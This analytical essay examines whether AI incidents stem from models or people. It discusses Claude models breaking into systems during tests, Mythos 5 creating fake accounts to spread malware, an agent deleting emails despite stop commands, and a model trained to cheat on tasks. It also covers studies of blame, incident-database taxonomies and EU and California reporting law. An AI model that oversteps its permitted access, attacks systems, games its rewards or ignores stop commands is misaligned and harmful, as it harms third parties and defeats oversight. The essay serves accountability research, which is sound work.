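"Rogue" is an odd word in the title of SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*, because the model had tried eight times to stop. Opus 4.6 can still share the blame for the break-in in the causal sense, because it never asked whether it was allowed to enter the machine. But if it had had a working way to exit, the run would probably have ended before the break-in.

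In the August post, Anthropic called for repairs to the test setup. It told its testing partners to confirm that each exercise is solvable, list what the model may attack, and watch the runs live. It also asked them to write limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the test that might turn out to be false.

In another incident, Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so better configuration would not have addressed the problem. Constantin (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* that the model told the person in charge of a real software project, "I don't think your warning is fair."

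### A decision about training

Anthropic looked for the origin of Mythos 5's biased reasoning and identified no single cause, but it found a decision that had probably made the problem worse. The company had trained two versions of the model, only one of which had practised on exercises designed to teach appropriate limits. In some of these exercises, a legitimate obstacle made the task impossible, and the model was rewarded only for accepting failure. The version without this training did slightly worse on Anthropic's safety tests at the time, but within the range of normal variation. Employees found it much more pleasant to use, so Anthropic released it.

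Anthropic now calls leaving out the exercises "a mistake stemming from imperfect information." In a later experiment, it continued training a half-trained copy of the model with more of these exercises. On a scale from 1 to 10, where higher means more biased reasoning, the copy averaged about 2.8 and the released Mythos 5 averaged 4.1. This comparison is much more informative than one between unrelated models because both started from the same half-trained model, but it used only 12 simulated scenarios.

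A second experiment tested the effect of bad training directly. Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 on exercises that it could pass by cheating, then put it into a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack. This version attacked in 38% of runs, while the ordinary Opus 4.8 and seven other released models never did. OpenAI had not published a comparison of this kind. Although the experiment involves a different model, it makes OpenAI's explanation more plausible.

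The cause inside Mythos 5 therefore also leads back to people, but to different people from those identified in July's account. Irregular and the staff who ran the tests were responsible for the open connection, while other staff at Anthropic chose which version of the model to release. Those who chose the version had little reason to expect a break-in, but they knew they were giving up some safety training for a model that people would like better. An investigation that stopped at the misconfigured network would have missed their decision.

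### METR's review

Almost everything known about these incidents comes from Anthropic. The company relied heavily on AI models to classify the results of its experiments and could not check every classification by hand. Its September account is more believable than the first because it is less flattering. It also describes worse harm. In July, Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.7 had extracted data but did not mention that the model had deleted a user's account.

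Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of all four incidents. Anthropic says that METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the break-ins and talk to employees, who may share confidential information. These terms are broader than METR's terms at OpenAI, where it could look only at a period of less than three weeks. The investigation was to last eight weeks at first, with an option to extend it.

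METR does not appear to have published its findings yet. Its list of updates contained nothing on these incidents in late November, but this is weak evidence because the list also omits METR's OpenAI investigation. METR published several other reviews of Anthropic in the autumn. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's own internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. METR had much better access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help competitors.

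Anthropic has released the transcript of the Mythos 5 run, so other researchers can read what the model saw and judge, without waiting for METR, how strong the signs were that the internet was real. It has not released the transcripts of the other incidents. In July it said it was withholding these to protect the organisations its models had attacked.

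## Experiments on whom people blame when AI causes harm

Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic each described an incident, and readers had to judge from the company's account whether people or the AI had caused it. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five studies of how ordinary people make that judgement, with nearly 700 participants in the UK and the US.

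Each participant read a short fictional report about a bank. In the basic version, a user named Henry Brown asks a popular AI system to "generate money quickly." The AI considers its options and decides to hack into customers' accounts, which costs the bank and its clients millions of dollars. Participants then scored Henry and the AI from 0 to 100 on how much each caused the losses, how much blame each deserved and how well each could have foreseen the result. They also estimated how likely the losses would have been without Henry and how likely without the AI, a version of the but-for test.

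In the first study, 50 people rated the AI at 80 on average for causing the losses and Henry at 42. For blame, the scores were 78 and 45. So people don't automatically attribute a harm to the user, at least when they know that the AI chose the crime.

### Who chose the hack

The second study, with about 160 people, varied how much the AI decided for itself. These are the average scores:

| Version | Cause: AI | Cause: Henry | Blame: AI | Blame: Henry |
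|---|---|---|---|---|
| Henry orders the hack | 62 | 82 | 47 | 87 |
| Henry asks for money, the AI chooses the hack | 80 | 51 | 74 | 50 |
| The AI chooses both the goal and the hack | 78 | 48 | 73 | 49 |

The two causal scores differed by 0.5 to 0.7 standard deviations, usually called a medium effect, so the difference ran the other way for many individuals.

The first row is plain misuse, and participants saw it that way. The results in the other two rows are almost the same, even though in the last version the AI develops a desire for power and decides for itself that it needs money. In July, Anthropic had counted the lack of any private goal as a reason to call its break-ins operational failures. But to these participants, an AI that chose a criminal way to reach somebody else's goal seemed just as much a cause of the harm as one with a goal of its own.

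### The same act by a human

In the third study, Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that the AI gave the instruction and Henry did the hacking. Comparing the two studies shows how people score a human and an AI for playing the same part:

| Part in the story | Cause score if an AI | Cause score if a human |
|---|---|---|
| Orders the hack | 56 | 82 |
| Carries out a hack that the other ordered | 62 | 84 |
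| Asks only for money | 27 | 51 |
| Chooses to hack and does it | 80 | 93 |

The human scored 13 to 26 points higher in every part. This is the best evidence in the five studies that people tend to blame humans more than AI, as one would expect if they naturally thought of AI as a tool.

Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see an AI as less free than a human, which would be a sensible reason to treat some of the roles differently. An AI system may well carry out an order, whereas most people would ignore a chatbot's order to rob a bank, so the human's order does more to bring about the crime. This explanation works less well for the last row, where nobody ordered the hack. The swapped stories are also rather strange, because the AI wants the money for its own political campaign, and some participants may not have taken them seriously.

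### Adding a developer and dividing the AI

The fourth study added the company that developed the AI. In one version, the company's tests had shown that the system could attack banks, but it released the system anyway to beat its competitors. In the other, it had not tested the system properly. Participants gave the developer 78 and 82 for causing the losses, close to Henry's 86 when he ordered the hack and above the AI's 73 when the AI chose it.

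Carro and Lagnado also report that when the AI had chosen the hack, the developer's presence lowered Henry's score, from 51 in the second study to 38 in the fourth, but did not significantly change the AI's. The evidence for this is weak. The AI's score also fell, by 6 points, and the difference between the two falls was not statistically significant. In the second study, Henry also wanted the money for a political campaign, a detail missing from the fourth. The first study didn't include that detail either, and Henry scored 42 there. A drop from 42 to 38 could easily be chance. However, the fourth study's story had Henry go grocery shopping while the AI worked unsupervised, which may have raised his score and hidden part of the developer's effect.

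In the fifth study, Carro and Lagnado split the AI into a language model, which made the plan, and an "agentic tool", which carried it out. When Henry had asked only for money, the tool scored 78 and the language model 69. When he had ordered the hack, the gap was only 5 points and could have been due to chance.

Henry's own score changed more. It was 25 when the AI had two parts and had chosen the hack, compared with 51 in the second study and 42 in the first. Participants seem to have divided the cause among more parties and left less for the user, even though they were free to give everyone a high score.

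### When a judgement is a mistake

Nobody can check these scores against the true cause because the bank is fictional. Someone who gives a human a higher score than an AI for the same act may be using the causal scale to express a belief that humans should answer for more. No experiment could refute that belief, because it is a preference about responsibility.

Participants' but-for estimates suggest that their causal scores partly reflect moral judgment. When Henry ordered the hack in the second study, people thought the losses about equally unlikely without Henry (24 out of 100) and without the AI (22), yet scored Henry 20 points higher as a cause. In the version with a developer, they put the chance of the losses at 59 without Henry and only 24 without the AI, perhaps because they assumed that some other criminal would have used the system. They still gave Henry 86 as a cause and the AI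 54. These answers are consistent if "cause" partly means "acted wickedly". But Henry's high score doesn't show that stopping him was the best way to prevent the losses, because the same people thought that removing the AI would reduce the chance of the losses more.

A judgement is also mistaken if it changes with a detail that could not have affected the event. Henry makes the same request and the bank loses the same money whether the report describes the AI as one system or two. If the scores measured only Henry's contribution, they should have stayed the same. Researchers can detect this kind of error without knowing the true cause, though here the evidence comes from comparing different groups of people.

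Carro and Lagnado asked what would have happened without the AI, but an investigator usually needs to know what would have happened with a different one. The most direct check would be to give people the facts of a real incident, ask them how often another model would do the same thing, and compare their estimates with replays like Anthropic's. Anyone who predicted that replacing Mythos 5 would make no difference would have been wrong, whatever they thought about responsibility. The same method could settle whether the tool or the language model deserved the higher score. If the hacking stopped with a new language model but continued with a new tool, the people who blamed the tool would have chosen the wrong part to fix.

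### Scapegoating the machine

Other research has found the opposite tendency. In 2020, Stanford's medical centre included only 7 of its more than 1,300 resident physicians in the first group to receive COVID-19 vaccines, and its leaders blamed "very complex algorithms." Joo begins *It's the AI's fault, not mine* with this case and asks whether people blame an AI more when it seems to have a mind.

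In Joo's first study, 180 people read stories based on real incidents in which AI systems caused harm, then divided 100% of the responsibility among the AI, its programmer, the company and the government. Each extra point on a seven-point scale of how much mind they saw in the AI was associated with assigning about 4 percentage points more responsibility to the AI and 3 fewer to the company.

The second study tested this in an experiment with 163 participants. Some read about an AI called Tay, described as a tall 30-year-old man who has a dog and whose favourite film is *Star Wars*. The others read about the same harm without the description. Those who read the description blamed the AI more, by about two-thirds of a point on a seven-point scale. Liking *Star Wars* has no bearing on who gets a vaccine, so the extra blame looks like a mistake and not just a preference.

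But the company did not get less blame in that study. It got less in the third study, where 101 people again had to divide up 100% of the blame, so any increase in the AI's share had to reduce someone else's. Both main results in the third study depend on statistical tests that look for a change in one direction only, and neither would be significant under the more usual two-sided test. In all three studies the AI got less blame than the humans, so Joo has better evidence that a human-like AI attracts blame than that companies escape it.

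*Blame attribution in human-AI and human-only systems* analysed tweets about AI incidents and found that people often held AI systems accountable for bad outcomes but judged humans by their intentions. This difference would favour a careless operator who meant well. Tweets are closer to how people discuss real accidents than invented stories are, but counting them can't show whether the AI in each case deserved the blame.

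These results are compatible with those of Carro and Lagnado. People give an AI more of the blame when it seems freer or more human, and they can still expect more of a human who does the same thing.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, during the US war with Iran, missiles hit an elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab. Airwars (2026), which tracks civilian deaths in war, counts at least 157 people killed, most of them children. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, describes "an immediate rush to blame AI". The US military was planning strikes with the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that uses Anthropic's Claude to scan and summarise documents. The New Republic's *Claude Is Guilt-Ridden About the War*, an opinion piece, compares Claude to "the missiles it directs."

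By 11 March, The New York Times (2026) had reported that officials thought the new technology was unlikely to be the cause and suspected a common human error. A Washington Post report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) the same day also pointed to a probable intelligence error on the target list. A week later, the OECD's AI-generated database entry *AI Targeting Error Leads to Civilian Deaths in Iran* (2026) still stated that an AI system, "reportedly Claude," had caused the error.

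Later reporting explained how the record came to be wrong. According to The Decoder, which cites the Los Angeles Times, an analyst noticed in 2019 that a building the military listed as a naval facility had changed, but recorded this in a tool that wasn't linked to the official target database. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cites CNN's sources as saying that senior officials ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence.

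The false record passes the but-for test easily. Military experts told Albergotti that the site would have come off the list if anyone had identified it as a school. Replacing Claude with another model would probably have changed nothing, because the new model would have worked from the same record.

The software may still have contributed. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation, in which people involved in the military's internal review said that Maven had recommended the site and that some staff trusted its recommendations too much. Maven had also cut work on target lists from hours to minutes, which left less time to notice the mistake. The Pentagon had not published its findings by 23 October. But none of these accounts describes Claude adding an error of its own, which a model-originated failure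 would require. Deadly mistakes of this kind also happened before Claude existed. In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (2026), Crootof recalls a 2015 US strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people. Removing Claude in response to Minab would have left the outdated entries in the database.

### Writers and readers of incident reports

The participants in these experiments were members of the public answering questions online, and trained investigators may judge differently. The participants also knew from the story exactly who had decided what, which investigators rarely know.

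People who had that information saw Henry as the main cause when he ordered the hack and the AI as the main cause when it chose to hack. This suggests that the tool framing does more damage through what writers leave out than through any fixed prejudice in readers. Amazon's statement about Kiro, for example, didn't mention any decision by the agent. The OECD entry on Minab instead leaves out human responsibility. Its summary mentions "outdated data and maps", but doesn't name any person or office that should have kept them up to date.

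Writers can therefore reduce both errors by stating who or what chose each harmful step, and what information and alternatives they had. They should leave out details that make the system sound human, since giving it a name and a dog was enough to shift blame in Joo's experiment. They should also name the developer and describe its testing. The story in the first study didn't mention the company that made the AI, so nobody could assign it any of the cause. Once the company was mentioned, people scored it at about 80.

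## How incident databases record causes

People who want to know how often AI harm comes from misuse usually consult a database. The AI Incident Database, a non-profit catalogue launched in 2020, is the most comprehensive collection so far, according to Hoffmann. The published counts list AI as the main cause of 71% of coded incidents, whereas records shaped by the tool framing would be expected to attribute too many incidents to people. But the label "AI" covers so much that this figure reveals little about failures that originate in the model.

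### From news article to entry

*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) explains how an article becomes an entry. Anyone can submit an article's text, author and date through a web form. An editor then checks whether the database already covers the event. If it does, the editor adds the article to the existing record. If not, the editor opens a new record with its own incident number. Later articles, lawsuits and company statements about the same event go into that record.

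To qualify as an incident, a specific event must involve harm or near harm that an AI system helped bring about. Editors judge the system's role with a but-for test, which asks whether the harm or near harm would have happened without it. Under the guide, the system need not be "the sole or dominant cause," so editors don't have to identify a single cause.

However, editors run this test only once, on the whole "AI system", which under the guide's definition can include the people who operate it, the software around it and the organisation's routines. The hypothetical database deletion passes the test, but so would the same deletion ordered by a resentful employee. A voice-cloning scam also passes, because the scammer needed the software to imitate somebody's daughter. The test therefore establishes that AI mattered, but not whether the model, its setup or its user made the difference.

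The editor then writes a cautious title and a description of about 500 characters, and fills in who developed the system, who deployed it, whom it harmed and which products were involved. None of these fields records the cause. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists an entry from February 2026 about an OpenClaw agent that reportedly tried to delete the emails of Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, despite commands to stop. If Yue was running the agent, she is both the deployer and the harmed party under the guide's definitions. An analyst counting deployers would find Yue's name, but would have to read the title to learn that the agent had ignored its user.

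The guide also excludes some failures that originate in the model. Editors normally leave out errors that stay inside a test, and they don't usually count a near miss if a built-in safeguard worked as designed. If a coding agent tries to wipe a database and its permissions stop it, the attempt may go unrecorded, even though the next customer may have looser permissions. Established high-risk industries routinely collect near misses, but *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found no widely adopted equivalent for AI.

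### Entity, intent and timing

Causes enter the record later, when researchers apply a taxonomy to the finished entries. The causal taxonomy from MIT's AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of AI risks, has three fields. "Entity" is the party that the reports present as the main cause. "Intent" is whether the outcome was an expected or an unexpected result of pursuing a goal. "Timing" is whether the problem arose before or after deployment. These are the counts from a July 2026 copy of the AI Incident Database's *MIT* page:

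| Field | Label | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | AI | 699 | 71% |
| | Human | 281 | 28% |
| | Other | 8 | 1% |
| Intent | Unintentional | 560 | 57% |
| | Intentional | 416 | 42% |
| | Other | 12 | 1% |
| Timing | After deployment | 958 | 97% |
| | Before deployment | 22 | 2% |
| | Other | 8 | 1% |

The counts in each field add up to 988, so each counted incident has exactly one label per field. Incident numbers had reached 1,618 by the end of July, so these counts leave out roughly four incidents in ten.

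AI is recorded as the main cause about two and a half times as often as humans are. These counts are good evidence against the simple claim that databases list people as the cause of incidents that machines caused.

But the two labels divide causes differently from the tool framing. "Human" covers improper use of a system and a developer's choice of poor training data, so a coder who knew about OpenAI's badly designed reward could label the goblins "human". "AI" covers harm from what a system decides or does, such as generating harmful content, which could include content that a user asked for.

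### What the label "AI" covers

A second MIT taxonomy sorts incidents by type of risk into seven domains, each divided into subdomains. In the same July copy, 261 incidents fell under "AI system safety, failures, and limitations". Of these, 253 were in the subdomain "lack of capability or robustness", meaning the system didn't work reliably. That leaves at most 8 for the other four subdomains, one of which is "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values". The page gives figures only for the five largest subdomains overall, so it doesn't show how many were in that one, but even 8 would be less than 1% of all coded incidents.

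This does not prove that models almost never act on tendencies of their own, because the definitions of the subdomains overlap. The one about AI's own goals covers systems that act against the goals of their designers or users, and it mentions reward hacking as one way this can happen. An agent that keeps deleting emails after its user tells it to stop fits this definition, but it also fits "lack of capability or robustness", because a reliable agent would have stopped. The coder has to choose one, and a news article will rarely contain the evidence needed to decide, such as whether the agent does the same thing when the request and the setup change.

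Many of the older entries also concern translation software, recommendation systems and cars with driver assistance, which had little scope to pursue a goal over many steps. Even of the 148 entries editors added between May and July 2026, Atherton puts only 11 in the group for agents and cybersecurity, and some of those are about criminals using AI.

The choice of subdomain matters because it suggests a fix. A developer who reads "lack of capability" will try to build a more capable model. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were already quite capable, and a more capable model with the same habits might have done more damage.

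But model-originated failures don't require a goal, as in the goblin example. When facial recognition software matches the wrong face, the error may not come from the request or the settings. Hoffmann found at least eleven entries about wrongful arrests that followed such mistakes. So 8 is much too low as a count of model-originated failures, and 699 is probably too high because it can include harms that people wanted.

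### Whose goal counts as intent

The definition of intent refers to "pursuing a goal" without specifying whose goal. This is a practical problem, because the published counts include 416 intentional incidents but only 281 with a human main cause and 8 with "other". Even if all 289 of those were intentional, AI would be the main cause of the other 127 intentional incidents. The real number is probably higher, since people also cause harm by accident.

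People, rather than AI systems, may have intended the harm in these cases, which number more than a hundred. Hoffmann describes accusations that online marketplaces, including Naver and Coupang in South Korea, rigged their ranking algorithms to favour their own products. A coder could reasonably give AI as the cause, because the algorithm did the ranking, and call the outcome intentional, because the company wanted it. A deepfake could receive the same labels. Both cases fit the tool framing well, yet both would add to the count of incidents attributed to AI.

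The Hugging Face break-in could be coded as intentional or unintentional, depending on whose goal the coder considers. The agents were trying to get information about the scorer, and breaking in was an expected step towards getting it. OpenAI wanted a measurement and didn't expect a break-in. A coder who chose "AI" and "intentional" would give this incident the same labels as a rigged search ranking. Adding a field for whose goal it was would distinguish the two.

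### Coding from press reports

A language model assigns all these labels. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes a tool in which Claude Sonnet uses the reports attached to an incident to summarise the event, identify the harms and choose the causal labels. In a separate request, the model rates the severity of the harms using only a structured list of them. Mylius separated the two requests because commentary in the original articles had contributed to wrong ratings. Even so, spot checks suggested that about 20% of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's.

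The causal labels come from the first request, in which the model still reads the commentary. Mylius doesn't report how much the commentary affects the labels, but a journalist's wording can easily change the apparent cause. A classifier might well choose "human" if it had only Axios' article on Anthropic's break-ins, which stressed the misunderstanding over internet access, but it would almost certainly choose "AI" if it had only ABC News' article, which described self-directed cyberattacks.

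Articles also tend to lack the facts a coder needs. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, analysed 962 incidents and 4,743 reports from the database. They accept earlier critics' finding that press coverage generally has too little technical detail for developers to learn what went wrong. The database's staff have invited companies to fill this gap, but only 5.8% of new incidents since then have a response.

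*Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026) attributes companies' silence to fear of lawsuits. McGregor, who founded the database, points out that an honest internal account of a failure would help an opposing lawyer. The companies that could test whether a model repeats its behaviour therefore have a reason not to publish the results. When a company does comment, as Amazon did about Kiro, the person coding the incident has little to check the comment against.

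Better disclosure would not always help. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) notes that the but-for question is about something that didn't happen, so it may be impossible to answer. Companies may also have incomplete logs or have lost them.

### MIT's check of the classifier

MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports a test of the method on 10 incidents. Two expert reviewers coded each incident separately and then settled their disagreements. MIT compared the agreed answers with those of eight language models, including the one its tracker uses. On the causal fields, every model matched the agreed answers more often than the reviewers had initially matched each other.

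This shows that the models read the reports about as well as experts do. The reviewers and the models could still agree on the wrong cause if a report was wrong about who was at fault, because MIT told the reviewers to use only the same reports.

The test was also easier than it sounds, because a third of the causal ratings were about timing, and labelling every incident in the database "after deployment" would match the published label 97% of the time. Ten incidents are too few to detect a moderate error rate. A model that gets the entity wrong 10% of the time would still have a 35% chance of getting it right in all ten. Only two of the ten came from the domain for system failures, so the test provides little evidence of whether a model can tell misalignment from lack of capability. MIT describes the study as a pilot and plans a larger one.

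### One main cause or several

In the invented case, most deletions would not have happened without both the careless model and the loose permissions, but a coder using MIT's fields must choose between "AI" and "human". In a database of a thousand such incidents, the totals would depend on which label the coder preferred when both were true, and readers couldn't tell that from the totals. MIT suggests that future versions could have coders score how relevant each category is instead of choosing one, which would largely solve this problem.

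Three of the six mechanisms in Hoffmann's scheme are intentional: harm by design, misuse, and attacks on AI systems. The unintentional ones are AI failures, failures of human oversight, and integration harm, in which a system works as intended but does damage where it is deployed.

One of Hoffmann's cases shows why an incident may need two labels. The testing organisation ETS used voice recognition to catch people who had taken an English exam for somebody else, and the software flagged 97% of recordings as suspicious. Two members of staff had to agree before ETS declared a result invalid. They agreed on more than half of the flagged tests, and the UK government then cancelled visas. Human oversight clearly failed, because people should have noticed that 97% was implausibly high. But the software also failed, and if it had worked, far fewer innocent people would have been flagged for review.

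In a random sample of 200 incidents, Hoffmann linked 89 to AI failure, more than to any other mechanism. In another 48, Hoffmann couldn't determine whether somebody had misused an ordinary model or built one to do harm. The tool framing would treat the two cases alike because a person intended the harm in both, but the developer is guilty only in the second. Hoffmann also treated borderline cases as unintentional unless there was evidence otherwise, which would lower the count of intentional harm.

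The Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF) taxonomy comes closest to recording what an accident investigator would want. Paeth and colleagues describe a process in which a coder records what the system was for, which techniques it used and which technical faults led to the harm. The coder also copies out the relevant passages from the reports, explains each classification and marks it as "known" or "potential". A coder could therefore list the Kiro agent's choice of action as a potential cause. GMF is less suited to misuse, since a deepfake scam may involve no technical fault.

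| Scheme | What the coder records | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MIT causal fields | One main cause, intent and timing | AI 71%, human 28% |
| MIT risk domains | One type of risk | Malicious actors and misuse 29%, system failures 26% |
| Hoffmann's mechanisms | Every mechanism that contributed | AI failure in 89 of 200 incidents |
| GMF | Technical faults, marked known or potential | 188 incidents coded by 2024 |

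The figures for failure differ so much partly because Hoffmann counts biased output as an AI failure, while MIT has a separate domain for discrimination. Sidhu and colleagues think having several taxonomies is useful because they address different aspects of an incident. But they add that nobody has applied any of the taxonomies to the whole database, so researchers can compare the classifications for only some incidents.

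### An influence campaign

Estimates of misuse vary just as much. In the July copy, 29% of incidents are in MIT's domain for malicious actors, but 42% are labeled "intentional". MIT now puts the intentional share at about half on its own tracker.

The tool framing describes many of these incidents well. A June 2026 entry in Atherton's list concerns accounts linked to China that reportedly used ChatGPT in covert campaigns to influence American debates about AI policy. People chose the subject, the audience and the deception. They could probably have written much the same posts with another chatbot of similar skill, but ChatGPT would not have started a campaign without them. The model acted as an amplifier by making their work faster or cheaper. An investigator might still ask whether the model should have refused, but looking for a hidden tendency in it would mostly waste time.

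In their guide, Atherton and McGregor tell editors to list the campaign's operators as the deployer, the chatbot as the system and the company that built it as the developer. They also warn that an account's language or themes are not enough to show that a government controls it.

Atherton places the campaign among 25 entries on political influence, but not all of them describe similar incidents. In one, Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, reportedly called a genuine video of the Israeli prime minister a deepfake. The entry's title doesn't mention anyone who wanted that answer. An analyst who counted all 25 entries as misuse would make the mistake that critics of the tool framing worry about.

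### Why the human share is rising

MIT reports that the share of incidents with a human main cause and the share that were intentional both rose every year from 2021 to 2025. Fraud and scams also made up a larger share each year, and systems that generate video, voices or images now account for about half of reported incidents. Because people carry out scams, more scams would raise the human share even if nobody changed how they assign causes. Another possible explanation is that journalists have become more willing to blame people.

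This effect could be large. Suppose coders blame a person in 90% of deepfake incidents and 10% of all others, and these rates stay fixed. If deepfakes grow from 20% of incidents to 50%, the share of incidents blamed on a person rises from 26% to 50%.

Looking at one type of system at a time can separate the two explanations. If the human share has also risen among incidents with cars or chatbots, the growth of deepfakes can't fully explain the trend. MIT's public chart has filters for purpose, cause and year, so anybody can make this comparison, but MIT's summary of the trends omits it. Until somebody makes it, the growth of deepfakes and fraud is the better explanation, because there is direct evidence of that growth and none yet of a change in how blame is assigned.

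Editors' choices also affect the totals. Atherton noticed manipulated videos around an election in Kosovo and went back through the local press for earlier cases. As a result, 14 of the 25 entries on political influence are about Kosovo. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs. Most of these entries describe fabricated videos or images of politicians and voters, so one editor's search could noticeably raise the human share for that period.

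*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* gives a more general reason to distrust trends in the database. The paper divides the history of a type of incident into phases, as epidemiologists do with an outbreak. For self-driving cars in California, it compares phases inferred from the database alone with phases based on reports that companies must file with the state. The two sets of phases agreed only slightly more than chance would predict, scoring 0.062 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. There is no official record of deepfakes to make a similar comparison.

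### The OECD's entry on Anthropic

The OECD's monitor is much larger, with about 18,100 incidents and hazards drawn from news articles. Its entries are AI-generated, and the OECD warns that they don't represent its official views. One entry, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul*, attributes the break-ins by Claude models to a malfunction of the models "due to misconfiguration of test environments".

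This explanation conflates giving the models open internet access with making them malfunction. If "malfunction" means that some of them continued after seeing signs that the target was real, the misconfiguration doesn't explain it, because other models often stopped in Anthropic's replays. The entry mentions a pause in training and changes to the organisation, but not Anthropic's later criticism of the models themselves. A reader who wanted to prevent a repeat would check the network settings and probably nothing else.

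The entry also lists the AI system's task as "event/anomaly detection", which is a plainer error because detection is a defender's job and the models were attacking.

From this text alone, a coder using MIT's fields could justify "AI", because the models malfunctioned, or "human", because people misconfigured the tests. The number of incidents is also unclear. The OECD has one entry for three organisations and six runs, and Sidhu and colleagues say the field has not yet solved the problem of when to count repeated failures as one incident. Claude Opus 4.7 would be responsible for four of six incidents if a database counted runs, but one of three if it counted organisations.

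The OECD's proposed form for incident reports offers a better method. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the form records whether the AI system was a direct cause or a contributing factor, has separate categories for human error, overreliance and intentional misuse, and includes space to describe failures in the data, the model and the wider system. Someone reporting Anthropic's break-ins could have entered the open connection as a human error and the models' disregard of the evidence as a model failure.

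## What the law requires companies to report

Incident databases depend on what journalists notice and what companies choose to disclose. The European Union and California require AI developers to report some incidents to the authorities. In the EU, a voluntary code calls for a root cause analysis that allows for a model-originated failure, but lawyers disagree about whether the EU's rules cover unreleased models. California's law covers them, and it comes closest to making model-originated failures a separate category. But it usually doesn't require a company to report anything until there are deaths, injuries or enormous losses.

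### Two duties in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act contains two reporting duties. Article 73 applies to high-risk AI systems, such as software that sorts job applications or decides which emergency patients a hospital treats first. Article 55 applies to the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act describes as having "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations.

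Under Article 73, a serious incident is an incident or malfunction that leads directly or indirectly to serious harm, as Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* explains. The harm can be to people's health, property or the environment. It can also be a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights.

The system's provider must report a serious incident as soon as it establishes "a causal link between the AI system and the serious incident", or a reasonable likelihood of one. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 73 Reporting of Serious Incidents* gives the final deadline as 15 days after the provider becomes aware of the incident. The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.73* gives shorter deadlines of ten days for a death and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure.

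The word "malfunction" would cover many model-originated failures, but the provider doesn't have to say whether one occurred. Suppose a hospital's triage software sends home a patient who then dies. The provider must report the death whether the model misclassified the symptoms or classified them correctly but a badly configured screen hid its warning. In both cases the causal link is to the whole system, much as it is in the AI Incident Database.

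The European Commission's (2025) draft guidance on Article 73 is meant to follow the OECD's reporting framework wherever possible. That could help, because the OECD's proposed form has separate places for human error and for failures in the model. But the guidance doesn't cover the duty in Article 55, which applies to companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

Article 55 requires providers to "keep track of, document, and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents and possible fixes, as worded in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*. The article sets no deadline in days and doesn't list what a report must contain.

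### Root causes in the Code of Practice

Those details are in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a voluntary code that companies can follow to show that they comply with the Act. (GPAI stands for general-purpose AI.) OpenAI has signed all of it. The reporting rules are in the *Safety & Security Chapter*, which the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, has put online. They set these deadlines for a first report:

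| Harm | Days after the company learns of its model's involvement |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks | 5 |
| Death | 10 |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 |

The first report covers the dates, the harm, the model, the chain of events and the company's response. The company must send an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident. The final report is due within 60 days of the resolution and must add a "root cause analysis with a description of the model's outputs" that led to the incident.

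The analysis must also describe what contributed to those outputs, "including the inputs used and any failures or circumventions of systemic risk mitigations." Inputs and failed safeguards belong mainly to the setup. Under the Code's glossary, "including" introduces the minimum a company must cover, and that minimum leaves out training. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI could have described the impossible tasks and the missing classifiers, omitted what training had rewarded, and argued that its answer was complete. A more candid company could discuss training in the same field of the report, since the general wording about contributing factors is broad enough to cover it.

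An appendix to the Code provides a good vocabulary for failures that originate in the model. It lists ten "model propensities" that can create risk, including misalignment with human intent, "colluding" with other AI models, and "lawlessness", which covers acting without reasonable regard for other people's legally protected interests. A separate list covers the setup, including access to tools, the level of human oversight and inappropriate use of the model. This division between model and setup is close to what an accident investigator needs. However, companies use these lists to identify risks in advance, and the reporting rules don't require them to choose an entry from either list after an incident.

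The Commission published a template for these reports on 4 November 2025. Its fields follow the Code's list, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025), so it doesn't add a separate field for the model's behaviour. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* points out that the template also has no field to show whether a report is the first, an update or the final one, although only the final one must include the root cause.

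### California's four kinds of incident

California's SB 53 is the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). It requires developers of the largest models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, and much sooner if lives are in immediate danger. Such an incident is any of these:

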